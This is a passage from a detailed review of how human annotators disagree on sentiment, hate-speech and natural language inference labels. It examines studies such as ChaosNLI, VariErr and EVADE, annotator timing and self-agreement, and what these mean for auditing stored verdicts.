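Herrmann, Obaidi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Subjectivity of Emotions in Software Projects*, instead chose texts at random within each label. They took 48 statements, with equal numbers labelled positive, neutral and negative, from each of two datasets of messages between programmers. One dataset came from the code-hosting site GitHub, and its creators had followed written guidelines that derived the label from the emotion expressed, with love and joy counted as positive and anger, sadness and fear as negative. The other, from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow,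 apparently had no guidelines.

The team analysed answers from 94 people with a computing background, about 70% of them students. The participants judged the statements by their own perception, without instructions. The team ordered the labels from negative through neutral to positive and took the median answer for each statement. This median matched the published label for 60 of the 96 statements: 33 of the 48 from GitHub and 27 of the 48 from Stack Overflow.

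The GitHub data also had all seven severe disagreements, in which the new readers' median label was the opposite of the published one. Six labels went from positive to negative and one from negative to positive. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the original annotators had responded to single words, while the new readers tried to guess the situation. The statement that went from negative to positive was "oh nice find, that's been bugging the crap out of me". The old label looks like a plain mistake, because although "bugging" and "crap" sound negative, the writer is thanking a colleague for finding a fault.

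The team's other example is less convincing. The statement "I have no idea either, I just trust the spray guys" had a positive label, probably because the guidelines list trust under love. The new readers called it negative. Herrmann and colleagues read "spray" as slang for firing a gun blindly, which would mean the writer was admitting to trying fixes at random. But Spray is also a toolkit for building web services in the programming language Scala. If the writer meant the people who made it, the old label was better. New readers who lack the context can therefore replace a correct label with a wrong one.

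### Where neutral ends

In the developer study, 26 of the 36 labels that changed went from positive or negative to neutral, a smaller change than a switch between positive and negative. The readers kept 29 of the 32 neutral labels, 21 of the 32 negative ones and only 10 of the 32 positive ones. The same readers would therefore have kept a larger share of the labels in a dataset with more neutral texts.

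These changes may reflect a different view of how strong a feeling must be before it counts. A programmer who writes "thanks, that works" is being polite and perhaps pleased, and we can't tell from the published labels how strong a feeling their annotators required.

Taking the median could also explain some of them. If 45 people call a statement positive, 45 call it negative and four call it neutral, the median is neutral, although only four people chose that answer. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues criticise a 2017 Twitter dataset for the same reason, because its averaging rule turns two votes for strongly positive, two for strongly negative and one for neutral into the gold label "neutral". Such a label could mean that a text has no sentiment or that people read it in opposite ways.

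Individual answers varied much more than the medians suggest. On average, a participant matched the published labels on 49% of the statements, and the highest match for any participant was 75%. A dataset that reproduces the typical reader's view fairly well can still be a poor predictor of a particular reader's view.

### Judging the author instead of the text

Missing context caused trouble in the programmers' messages, and one way to supply it is to show annotators more of the author's writing. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with tweets from three published datasets in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*. For each tweet, they looked for two others by the same person, preferably on the same topic. Three of the researchers then labelled the set independently, using search engines but not language models, and discussed disagreements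 until they agreed.

| Task | Tweets | Labels changed | Share | Krippendorff's alpha before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment towards a topic | 120 | 28 | 23.3% | 0.71 |
| Stance on a political or religious issue | 491 | 156 | 31.7% | 0.68 |
| Hate speech | 76 | 37 | 48.7% | 0.52 |

Xiao and colleagues call all the changed labels errors, and some clearly were. Annotators had often labelled tweets containing "#repealthe8th" as opposing legal abortion. The hashtag refers to the Eighth Amendment to the Irish constitution, which restricted abortion, so people who used it wanted abortion to be legal. The original annotators probably didn't know this, and would presumably have changed their answer if told.

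Other labels changed because the new annotators judged the author's attitude, which was assumed to stay the same for up to two years, rather than a single tweet. If one of the three tweets was clearly positive and the others were unclear, the answer was positive. If someone usually likes a phone but curses it one afternoon, the original label on the angry tweet would count as wrong, even if the first annotator read the tweet correctly.

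One tweet in the sentiment set announced Amazon's Prime Day sale and linked to a news story about its promised deals. The researchers found two more headlines about good deals from the same account and changed the tweet's label from negative to positive. A reader could reasonably call the tweet neutral because the account was reporting news, but the original dataset had no neutral category.

The team picked hate speech tweets on which the original three annotators had disagreed, but it did not select the sentiment tweets that way. The lower agreement on hate speech therefore doesn't show that hate speech is harder to label than sentiment. The 48.7% rate covers only disputed tweets that were still online, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the dataset.

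It is also unclear whether the extra tweets caused the changes in the hate speech labels. The team tested three language models against the new labels, with one tweet per author and with three. The extra tweets raised accuracy on sentiment by 15 to 21 points, but on hate speech each model got only one to three more of the 76 tweets right. The researchers had adopted the United Nations definition of hate speech, which the original annotators had not used, and this may explain more of the changes.

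### Annotators who worked at the same time

A dataset's reported agreement can also depend on when its annotators worked. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, label 3,565 tweets in a training batch and seven further batches. The labelling software recorded the time of every answer. The team measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that random answers would be spread evenly over the labels.

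| Time between the first and last annotator | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

In terms of votes, the first row means that all three annotators gave the same label to about 98% of the tweets, and the last row means that they did so for about 60%. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. They suggest that people who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and views of borderline cases, and they recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window.

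But agreement also fell from batch to batch, from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the seventh, and the early batches had the shortest gaps between annotators. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The team reported no comparison of short and long gaps within the same batch.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, the training batch and the first four batches together must have had a kappa of about 0.86 to produce the overall value of 0.76. If all 901 tweets labelled within a minute came from these batches, the other tweets in them had a kappa of about 0.76, which narrows the gap from 33 points to 22. Later batches therefore seem to explain only part of the gap.

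Deadlines could explain why the later batches were worse. The fifth, in which agreement dropped most sharply, coincided with the end of a university quarter, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Students under pressure may have spread their work over more days and paid less attention. The team found that two of the three annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which it interprets as inattentive labelling. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because a careful annotator would also produce runs of about 1.6 if the tweets had the dataset's mix of labels and came in random order. A somewhat larger share of neutral or negative tweets in the later batches could account for the increase.

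Deadlines can't easily explain why agreement fell from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap passed a minute, then stayed at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. Tiredness and changing standards should take longer than a minute to appear. The number of tweets in each row suggests that the three annotators may have sat together and discussed their answers. If they had started together but worked at their own pace, they would soon have drifted apart, and many tweets should have had gaps of a few minutes. But only 120 tweets had gaps of between a minute and an hour, while 901 had gaps of under a minute, so the annotators must have stayed almost in step for hundreds of tweets.

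The team states that the annotators worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels. But the software would not have recorded a conversation, and 98% agreement is remarkably high for a task in which negative and neutral are so hard to tell apart. If the annotators did confer, the 98% measures how well they reached joint decisions, and the shared labelling sessions the team suggests would raise agreement without making the labels more reliable. The 80% agreement on tweets labelled a minute to a day apart may be a better estimate of how often attentive annotators agree, although it is based on only 506 tweets.

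The tweets labelled within a minute may also have been easier. The team found that agreement was almost unrelated to a tweet's length or to how confidently software identified its language as Setswana. But neither measure shows whether the feeling in a tweet is clear, since a short tweet in plain Setswana can be sarcastic. Asking the three annotators to relabel the 901 tweets separately would help settle the matter.

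The same doubt would apply to reference verdicts. If the judges gave them together in one sitting, their near-perfect agreement may come partly from talking to each other. A later judge working alone would then seem to fall short of a standard that the original judges might not have met alone either.

### Which changes are corrections

The annotators who misread the "nice find" message and the Irish hashtag would probably withdraw their labels if they heard the reason, so those changes are corrections. Of the 277 rejected labels in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, 34 are on mixed sentences, where the original annotator might have been able to defend the label. The other 243 changes are more likely to be corrections, although another reader might well restore some of the old labels.

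A single polarity label cannot fit a mixed sentence. An annotator who chose "positive" could defend the label by pointing to the positive half, and changing it to "negative" would only leave out the positive half instead of the negative one. Such texts need several labels or a published spread of votes. A "mixed" category helps if annotators recognise the conflict, as they did with the iPhone tweet, but Kenyon-Dean's workers mostly did not use it for the tweets on which they disagreed.

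Texts on the border of neutral are a different case, because one label may be enough but two neighbouring labels fit about equally well. In the Setswana data, 1,448 of the pairwise disagreements were between negative and neutral, more than three times as many as between positive and neutral, the next most common pair. The annotators had a written rule to label factual statements about bad events neutral and explicit judgments negative, but they still disagreed about indirect and ironic remarks on politics. Clearer instructions would therefore probably reduce these disagreements but not eliminate them.

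An auditor should therefore give more weight to a move from positive to negative than to a move to neutral. In the developer study, new readers without instructions changed 36 of 96 verdicts but reversed only seven. An overseer that changes old sentiment verdicts at a similar rate, mostly to neutral, may be behaving no differently from a new group of people. One that reverses a third of them probably has a different standard or has misunderstood the texts. This inference rests on one small survey, and an auditor would need to measure the normal rate of reversals on the verdicts being audited.

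## Many more labels, with reasons, for natural language inference

Most of the sentiment studies collected only a few votes per text and no reasons, so they could seldom show whether an annotator who disagreed had made a mistake or held a defensible view. Researchers who study natural language inference have collected up to 100 votes on a single item. In some projects, annotators have also explained their labels and later judged those explanations.

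In natural language inference, annotators decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). One SNLI premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached. The hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the gold label is entailment. When researchers later asked 100 people, they split evenly between entailment and neutral. Some readers presumably think that anyone under a parachute is falling to safety, while others think that a person gliding for pleasure was never in danger.

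### Fifty judgments on a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether such disagreement is just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 crowd workers judge each pair. Workers moved a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true, with the middle meaning it could be either. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

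If the disagreement were noise, the judgments on a pair should scatter around one true value in a bell curve. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten judgments and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture of as many curves as the data seemed to need. They then checked which model better predicted the ten. For most pairs, the single curve did as well as the mixture. For about 20%, the mixture included a second curve that covered more than a fifth of the judgments, and such extra curves generally improved the predictions. People split, for example, on whether swatting something is always forceful.

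The 20% may include pairs on which people did not form two camps. If most workers push the slider all the way to "definitely true" and the rest are spread out towards the middle, two bell curves will fit better than one, even though everybody leans the same way. The question itself may also have split people. A worker who found a hypothesis possible but unlikely could reasonably leave the slider in the middle, because the hypothesis was still open, or move it towards false, because the question was how likely it was.

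Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether readers disagree because they fill in missing context differently, and found that disagreement grew when readers saw more context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. Some workers saw only the two words, others saw both sentences, and others saw the hypothesis with the whole paragraph around the premise. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 with the words alone, 0.41 with the sentences, and 0.56 with the paragraph. People broadly agreed, for instance, that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about what people do on a particular canal, one group decided that the hypothesis was false and a smaller group still thought it was open.

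The researchers acknowledge that carelessness could explain some of the extra variance, since longer texts are also more tiring to read. Their measure of how far people split into groups rose from words to sentences, but not from sentences to paragraphs. The experiment provides no evidence that more context would settle these disagreements, and only weak evidence that it makes them worse.

The most common judgment matched the published label for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. When Bowman and colleagues collected extra votes for SNLI, about one in eleven of the writers' labels failed to win a majority, compared with one in five here. The slider probably explains much of the difference, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski turned positions into labels by cutting the scale into equal thirds, so a worker who thought a hypothesis fairly likely could count as having chosen entailment.

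### A hundred votes on the closest calls

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the original three options, so the new labels are easier to compare with the old ones. They built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI. They chose pairs whose gold label had won three of the five original votes.

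They also relabelled the whole development set of αNLI, a related dataset in which annotators choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Each item originally had a single label.

Because the team was studying disagreement, it couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the work. Instead it collected 50 labels for some easy items and kept those on which more than 95% of people agreed as test items. New workers had to answer five of these correctly before they could start. About one in ten later items was also a test item, and the team blocked workers who got too many wrong. For the inference pairs, 40% of applicants failed the first test. This screening removes people who can't do the task, while still allowing workers to disagree on hard pairs. But the instructions also warned workers that software would estimate their accuracy, which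 may have led some to choose the answer they expected from others.

| Source | Items | Original votes per item | New majority differs from gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI, whole development set | 1,532 | 1 | 10.6% |
| SNLI, pairs with three matching votes | 1,514 | 5 | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI, pairs with three matching votes | 1,599 | 5 | 31.8% |

Some of the reversals were nearly unanimous. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. In a MultiNLI pair, someone sees a man cocking his pistols, and the hypothesis is that the man was preparing to fire them. The gold label was neutral, but 94 of the new workers chose entailment.

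To see whether the new majorities were stable, the team asked another 100 people about 200 items from each source. The second panel's majority label matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items, 86% of the MultiNLI items and 97% of the αNLI items. It matched the original gold labels on only 78%, 66% and 89%, respectively. The two panels also split in similar proportions, so the disagreement is reproducible too.

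All nine language models that the team tested matched the new majority label more often than the old label on SNLI, but matched the old label more often on MultiNLI. The best model matched 67% of the old MultiNLI labels and 64% of the new ones. Training on the writers' labels might explain the MultiNLI result, but it can't explain the SNLI result, because SNLI's training labels came from writers in the same way.

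### What five votes can settle

Chance alone could account for many of the changed labels. As the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split showed, two panels of five drawn from the same population often choose different gold labels. The more popular label wins a panel if three, four or five members choose it:

P = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

Two such panels agree if both choose the popular label or both choose the other one. The probability of this is only 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.57, even though nobody has changed their mind.

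| Share of people who prefer the more popular label | Chance that a panel of five chooses it | Chance that two panels of five agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 57% |
| 70% | 84% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% |

With 99 people on each panel, two panels would agree about 96% of the time, even with a 60 to 40 split.

The table gives probabilities for a panel whose vote is not yet known. ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which the first panel was closely divided, and for those the old label is much less reliable. If a share p of people prefer one of two labels, a panel of five votes three to two for that label with probability 10p³(1−p)² and three to two against it with probability 10p²(1−p)³. Given a three-to-two split, the probability that the panel chose that label is the first divided by the sum of the two, which is p. So if 76% of people prefer a label, a panel of five that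 splits three to two has chosen the less popular label 24% of the time.

That is close to what happened with SNLI. Entropy measures how evenly people divide on a pair. It is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if they split evenly between two labels. The SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI have an average entropy of 0.80, the same as a 76 to 24 split. We would therefore expect chance to change about a quarter of these gold labels, and about a quarter did change. People were more divided on the MultiNLI pairs, with an average entropy of 1.07, which fits the higher rate of change in those labels. This calculation is rough, because pairs vary widely around the average and one of the five original votes came from the writer, who chose the label before writing the sentence.

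The writer's vote helps explain how a label that later annotators rejected 93 to 7 could have become the gold label. If the writer of the headphones hypothesis meant it to be true, only two of the other four annotators had to agree. If each had a 7% chance of agreeing, at least two would do so about 2.7% of the time. SNLI's development set has 10,000 pairs, so we should expect a few such cases.

Stored verdicts from small panels would presumably have the same problem. On cases where 60% of people favour one verdict, an overseer that always gave the more popular verdict would disagree with 32% of the verdicts from panels of five. An auditor who had kept only each panel's winning verdict couldn't tell these disagreements from mistakes by the overseer. Larger vote counts, like those in ChaosNLI, show which cases are close, and researchers have since compared 32 AI judges with such counts.

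### A pattern that depended on the selection

The pairs in ChaosNLI are a small and unusual part of the development sets. About 15% of SNLI pairs and 16% of MultiNLI pairs had a gold label with exactly three of the five votes, while more than half had a unanimous vote. The rates of 25% and 32% therefore can't be applied to the full sets. As a share of all the development pairs, Nie and colleagues report that 3.8% of labels changed for SNLI and 5.1% for MultiNLI. But these figures are right only if no label with four or five votes would change. A pair on which people divide 60 to 40 will get a vote of four to one or five to zero about 42% of the time, so ChaosNLI must have left out many contested pairs.

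Two studies by one researcher show that the selection can also create misleading patterns. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, asked whether words such as "not", "few", "every", "most" and "only" make people disagree more. If some dogs bark, then some animals bark, but if no dogs bark, it doesn't follow that no animals bark. Readers who assume they can always replace a word with a more general one will go wrong when a word like "no" reverses the direction of the inference.

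Choi used a program to tag ChaosNLI's hypotheses for such words. Hypotheses that contained them had more divided votes in about 64% of comparisons with hypotheses that didn't. Choi warned that this result was sensitive to tagging errors, and that these words and similar features explained only a few percent of the variation between pairs.

In July 2026, Choi looked for the same pattern in the full development sets, which contain almost 30,000 pairs with five votes each (*Selection Shapes the Boundary*, 2026). Choi had recorded the plan beforehand in the project's own repository, which is weaker evidence of timing than a public registry. Choi predicted less agreement on hypotheses with the tagged words but found slightly more, equivalent to winning 52% to 53% of comparisons, where 50% means no difference. These differences were all smaller than the minimum Choi had decided in advance to treat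 as meaningful. Choi therefore doesn't claim that the effect runs the other way, only that the original pattern probably holds just for pairs with close votes.

The first study measured disagreement with 100 votes and the second with five. Five votes can't distinguish a 90 to 10 split from a 95 to 5 split very well, so the second study may have missed a real difference. Choi replies that a coarser measure should shrink an effect, not reverse its sign. But the reversed effects are so small that their sign is weak evidence. Collecting 100 labels for a random sample of the development sets would settle the question. Until then, other explanations of disagreement that rest on ChaosNLI have the same limitation, including the one Chen and colleagues drew from its pairs with unclear reference.

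### Annotators judge their own reasons

Even with 100 votes on a pair, we can't tell whether the minority is mistaken. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by asking annotators to justify their labels. They chose 500 pairs at random from the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI. The four annotators were computational linguistics students and one of the researchers.

Each of the four annotators gave every pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, all four saw every label and explanation for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

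In one pair, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as five or six cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose neutral because the premise doesn't give a maximum price, and all four later accepted both of their explanations. The third chose entailment, with an explanation that all four rejected. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but rejected this explanation on seeing it again. Entailment and contradiction therefore both counted as errors. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the explanation for contradiction, so that label counted as an error only because the annotator who chose it had rejected the explanation.

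In total, the annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 judgments of them. The table counts each label once per pair, no matter how many annotators gave it.

| Stage | Labels on the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Without labels whose authors all rejected their explanations | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Without labels that colleagues rejected | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

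Annotators withdrew 129 of their 878 labels, or 14.7%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators found errors on 188 of the 500 pairs, but 129 labels can belong to at most 129 pairs. The figure of 188 presumably includes every pair on which an annotator rejected one of their own explanations, even if the label was kept because another annotator still stood by it.

The 14.7% is the share of their own labels that the annotators couldn't defend later, although they had spent about three minutes on each pair. It isn't an error rate for MultiNLI's gold labels, which they didn't review. The pairs were among the most contested in the corpus, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary ones. Some annotators may have changed their minds after reading their colleagues' explanations, and people who label the same inference pair twice sometimes change their answers anyway.

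After annotators reviewed the labels and withdrew some of their own, pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels, so much of the original variation was not due to slips. Annotators were especially unlikely to withdraw neutral labels. Colleagues alone rejected 92 of the 153 explanations for neutral that were ruled out in review, while the annotators who wrote those 92 stood by them. The study had no outside check, so it is unclear who was right about them.

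### Predicting which labels people withdraw

Going back to annotators is expensive, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether other evidence could predict the withdrawals. They used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspect, then compared the top of each ranking with the labels the annotators had withdrawn.

| Basis for the ranking | Withdrawn labels among the top 100 |
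|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 18 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the explanations | 21 |
| Datamaps | 24 |
| Fewest of the 100 ChaosNLI votes | 35 |
| Fewest of the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4's scores for the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from colleagues | 47 |

Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology train a small model on the labels and record the probability it gives each label during training. Datamaps flags labels with a low average probability, while Metadata Archaeology flags those whose record resembles that of known errors. Both did little better than random order, which suggests that methods of this kind don't separate mistakes well from unusual but defensible labels. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the colleagues, but unlike the two training-based methods it could read the explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage over them came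 from the explanations.

No method did well. At least one author still defended more than half of the labels with the fewest approvals from colleagues, and 65 of the 100 labels with the fewest ChaosNLI votes. Authors are more likely to withdraw unpopular labels than others, but an auditor who treated every unpopular label as a mistake would usually be wrong by the authors' own account. This may be partly because ChaosNLI workers could choose only one label, so a label that many of them considered a good second choice could still get few votes.

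In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the annotators with four language models, two Llama and two Qwen, and used the same 500 pairs. Each model had to write every distinct explanation it could find for each of the three labels, or decline if a label couldn't reasonably be justified. It then scored each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it supported its label. If all the explanations for a label scored below a cut-off, the label counted as an error. The team chose the cut-offs partly by how well the remaining labels matched the human ones.

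The models almost never declined to explain a label. Three of the four wrote explanations for all three labels on every pair, while people had used an average of 1.76 labels per pair. When the models scored explanations one at a time, their average scores were between 0.71 and 0.85. They scored more strictly when competing explanations appeared together, which is how the VariErr annotators had seen them. Testing each model with three ways of presenting the explanations gave 12 set-ups. The best set-up, which used the larger Llama model, put 31 withdrawn labels in its top 100. The others put between 12 and 26 there, compared with 15 for random order.

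Zuo and colleagues also trained two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the labels and compared their predictions with ChaosNLI's votes on other pairs. The predictions got worse when the team removed the labels that annotators had withdrawn, but removing labels that the language models had rejected gave better results. The team takes this as evidence that language models can improve a dataset more than human reviewers can.

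This evidence is mixed. Removing the rejected labels raised the F1 score for predicting the most popular label in all 24 comparisons with removing nothing. But in 23 of them, it moved the predicted vote shares further from the real ones, as measured by KL divergence (lower is better). KL divergence also favours predictions that spread the votes evenly. BERT scored 0.170 when trained on the human labels and 0.118 when trained on data that gave all three labels equal weight on every pair, and so contained no information about the pairs. Removing any labels makes the training data less evenly spread, so a worse KL score doesn't show that the annotators were wrong to withdraw them.

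ChaosNLI's votes are also an imperfect standard for error detection, because they include the mistakes of 100 crowd workers. If 20 of them misread a sentence, a model that predicts their votes perfectly reproduces the misreading.

### Different labels, the same reason

Explanations can show that two people who chose different labels read the sentences in the same way. In an example from *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the premise is that a woman is preparing dinner in the kitchen, and the hypothesis is that she is making dessert. Two annotators pointed out that the premise doesn't mention dessert. One called the pair neutral because dessert was still possible, and the other called it a contradiction because dessert isn't dinner.

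People can also agree on a label for different reasons. Both annotators of another pair thought a man in an Alaska sweatshirt could not be wearing a tank top. One said he couldn't wear both, and the other said Alaska is usually too cold for tank tops.

Hong and colleagues had a trained student sort the explanations in VariErr and in LiveNLI, a similar dataset of 122 pairs, into eight categories of reasoning. The categories include paraphrase and word meaning, information the premise doesn't mention, logical conflict, and inference from background knowledge. A second student independently sorted 100 explanations from each dataset, and the two students' agreement had a kappa of 0.79 for VariErr and 0.83 for LiveNLI.

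The team found that individual annotators have habits in how they label and explain pairs. In VariErr, one annotator pointed to something the premise doesn't mention in 44% of their explanations, while another relied on background knowledge in 30%. Each annotator's share of neutral labels also varied, from 44% to nearly 60%. The team compared four LiveNLI crowd workers on the same pairs and found that one used background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Replacing one member of a small panel could therefore change its labels systematically. The panel calculation above leaves out this effect because it treats all voters as random draws from the same population.

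In VariErr, annotators who all chose the same label also tended to give the same kind of reason. Their agreement on the category of reason was 0.76, compared with 0.56 on pairs where the labels split two to two. In LiveNLI, the corresponding values were 0.62 and 0.60, so agreement on the label was barely related to agreement on the reasoning. The LiveNLI figures come from only 115 pairs and four people.

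An explanation can establish that a label was a slip. In one VariErr pair, the premise is that the Jesuits made little effort to convert people in Asia, and the hypothesis is that they helped to convert them. One annotator chose entailment and explained that both sentences suggest "that the speaker does not understand", which looks like an explanation for some other pair. All four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who had written it. We couldn't have distinguished this slip from an unusual reading by the vote alone.

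Explanations can also show what a disagreement is about. The two people who differed over dessert would probably agree if the instructions specified whether a different course of a meal counts as a contradiction. People who differ over whether swatting is always forceful disagree about what a word means, and instructions could only impose one meaning.

But a good explanation is weak evidence for a label, since language models could produce one for nearly every label on every pair. Similarly, an annotator who tends to choose neutral can usually point to something the premise doesn't mention, and the explanation doesn't show whether they noticed this before or after choosing the label. Under VariErr's rule, an annotator who always stands by their labels is never counted as making an error.

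The procedure needs the original annotators and their reasons, and most old datasets have neither. An auditor collecting reference verdicts now could store each judge's reasons and ask the judges to review them a month later, before using the verdicts to check an overseer. For existing verdicts without reasons, new judges could write the best case they can for the old verdict and for the overseer's. If they can't make a reasonable case for the old verdict, it was probably a slip, but even if they can, the original judge may not have had that case in mind. Nobody has tested either procedure on verdicts about AI systems.

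## The same annotators asked again

The VariErr annotators could see their old labels when they reviewed them a month later. Other researchers have asked people the same question again without showing them their first answers. The share of items that get the same answer both times is called intra-annotator agreement, or self-agreement.

Few researchers measure whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of language-processing papers in September 2022 and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 reported self-agreement, though the team acknowledges that many of the others had no reason to. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. In most of the 56, researchers collected the repeat answers in the same session as the first ones, so people may have remembered what they said. None of the 56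 treated a changed answer as anything but a fault in the work.

### Sixteen people, two weeks apart

The team then ran its own experiment with 50 items from each of four datasets: offensive posts, tweets from Kenyon-Dean's sentiment collection, MultiNLI sentence pairs, and texts for anaphora resolution, in which annotators decide whether an expression such as "it" refers to anything. American crowd workers labelled all 200 items using the original instructions, and did so again two weeks later. Of the 30 who started, 16 finished both rounds.

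| Task | Two people give the same answer | One person gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Natural language inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora resolution | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The annotators changed about a quarter of their answers. The team had deliberately picked items on which the original annotators disagreed a lot, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary items. Every annotator's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the result. Agreement corrected for chance was poor, with an average kappa of 0.23 for one person answering twice and 0.04 for two different people.

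The two columns can be combined in a simple model. Suppose that each person has a fixed probability of giving each answer to an item, and that their two answers are independent draws. Then

disagreement between two people = one person's disagreement with themselves + lasting differences between people

On this model, the 33.3% disagreement between two people on these items consists of 25.8% that would also have appeared if one person had answered twice and 7.5% from lasting differences between people. Wavering therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the disagreement, and its true share is higher if people remembered some of their first answers. Lasting differences were largest for natural language inference, at 14 points, compared with 4 to 6 points for the other tasks. This fits the earlier finding that individual annotators have habits in how they label and explain sentence pairs.

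### A matrix that the experiment could not confirm

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of agreement together would show why people label an item differently. They proposed the following matrix. The percentages are the shares of the 200 items that fell into each box.

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each person repeats their answer | Subjective: people hold different but steady views (14.5%) | Straightforward (40.0%) |
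| People change their answers | Ambiguous or difficult, or careless work (36.5%) | Systematic errors, or a change in everyone's values (9.0%) |

The last box looks odd because people who waver shouldn't agree with each other much, but they could if they all changed their minds in the same direction. For example, everybody might call a joke harmless one year and, after a scandal, offensive the next. They would agree with each other both times but not with their earlier selves. Abercrombie and colleagues give the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements as events that might cause such a shift. Two weeks is presumably too short for that, so most of the 9% is probably due to chance.

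To test the matrix, two postdoctoral researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix were correct, subjective items would have had higher self-agreement than ambiguous ones. The three groups didn't differ significantly in either kind of agreement (p = 0.26), and the team reported that it had failed to validate its theory.

However, the test was too weak to be strong evidence against the matrix. The two researchers often disagreed about how to classify the items, with a kappa of 0.47 for natural language inference, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. They settled their differences by discussion, but a standard that two trained readers can't apply consistently could hide a real pattern. Each item's position in the matrix was also uncertain. With 16 people per item, chance alone gives an item's self-agreement a standard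 deviation of about 11 points, and the observed standard deviation was only 16, so many items may have been placed in the wrong box.

A better test would use items whose flaws are known in advance, such as sentences written to have two meanings, and ask more people to label each item more than twice. Until someone runs such a test, low self-agreement on an item shows that people change their labels for it, but not that the item is ambiguous.

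### Hate speech in two languages

Two years earlier, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reported a similar experiment on hate speech. Native German speakers fluent in English labelled 96 short texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not. They labelled the same texts again two to eight weeks later. The results cover the 22 people who passed every attention check.

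On average, these annotators gave the same answer 74.5% of the time when asked again, and two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time. Self-agreement was almost the same in the later experiment, although here the team hadn't chosen the texts for being contested. The team also gave annotators only a short definition of hate speech, to bring out their personal views. The paper mentions a study of abusive language in which closely supervised experts had a self-agreement kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for these crowd workers, so the share of answers that changed here, about a quarter, is not a fixed rate of human error.

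One annotator repeated only 20.0% of their answers, while the most consistent repeated 91.6%. Someone clicking at random on a yes-or-no question would repeat about half, so this annotator must have systematically changed how they answered. They may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the most obvious cases in the other. That would have let them pass the attention checks, which were clear-cut examples of hate speech. Without this annotator, the average rises to about 77%.

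Annotators repeated 76.9% of their answers when a text came back in the other language and 72.3% when it came back in the same one. The team had expected the opposite, because studies have found that people feel swearwords less strongly in a second language and sometimes judge moral dilemmas differently. Only 8 of the 22 annotators showed the expected pattern. There were too few texts and people to conclude that translation makes anyone more consistent, but the results suggest that language matters less than people's ordinary inconsistency.

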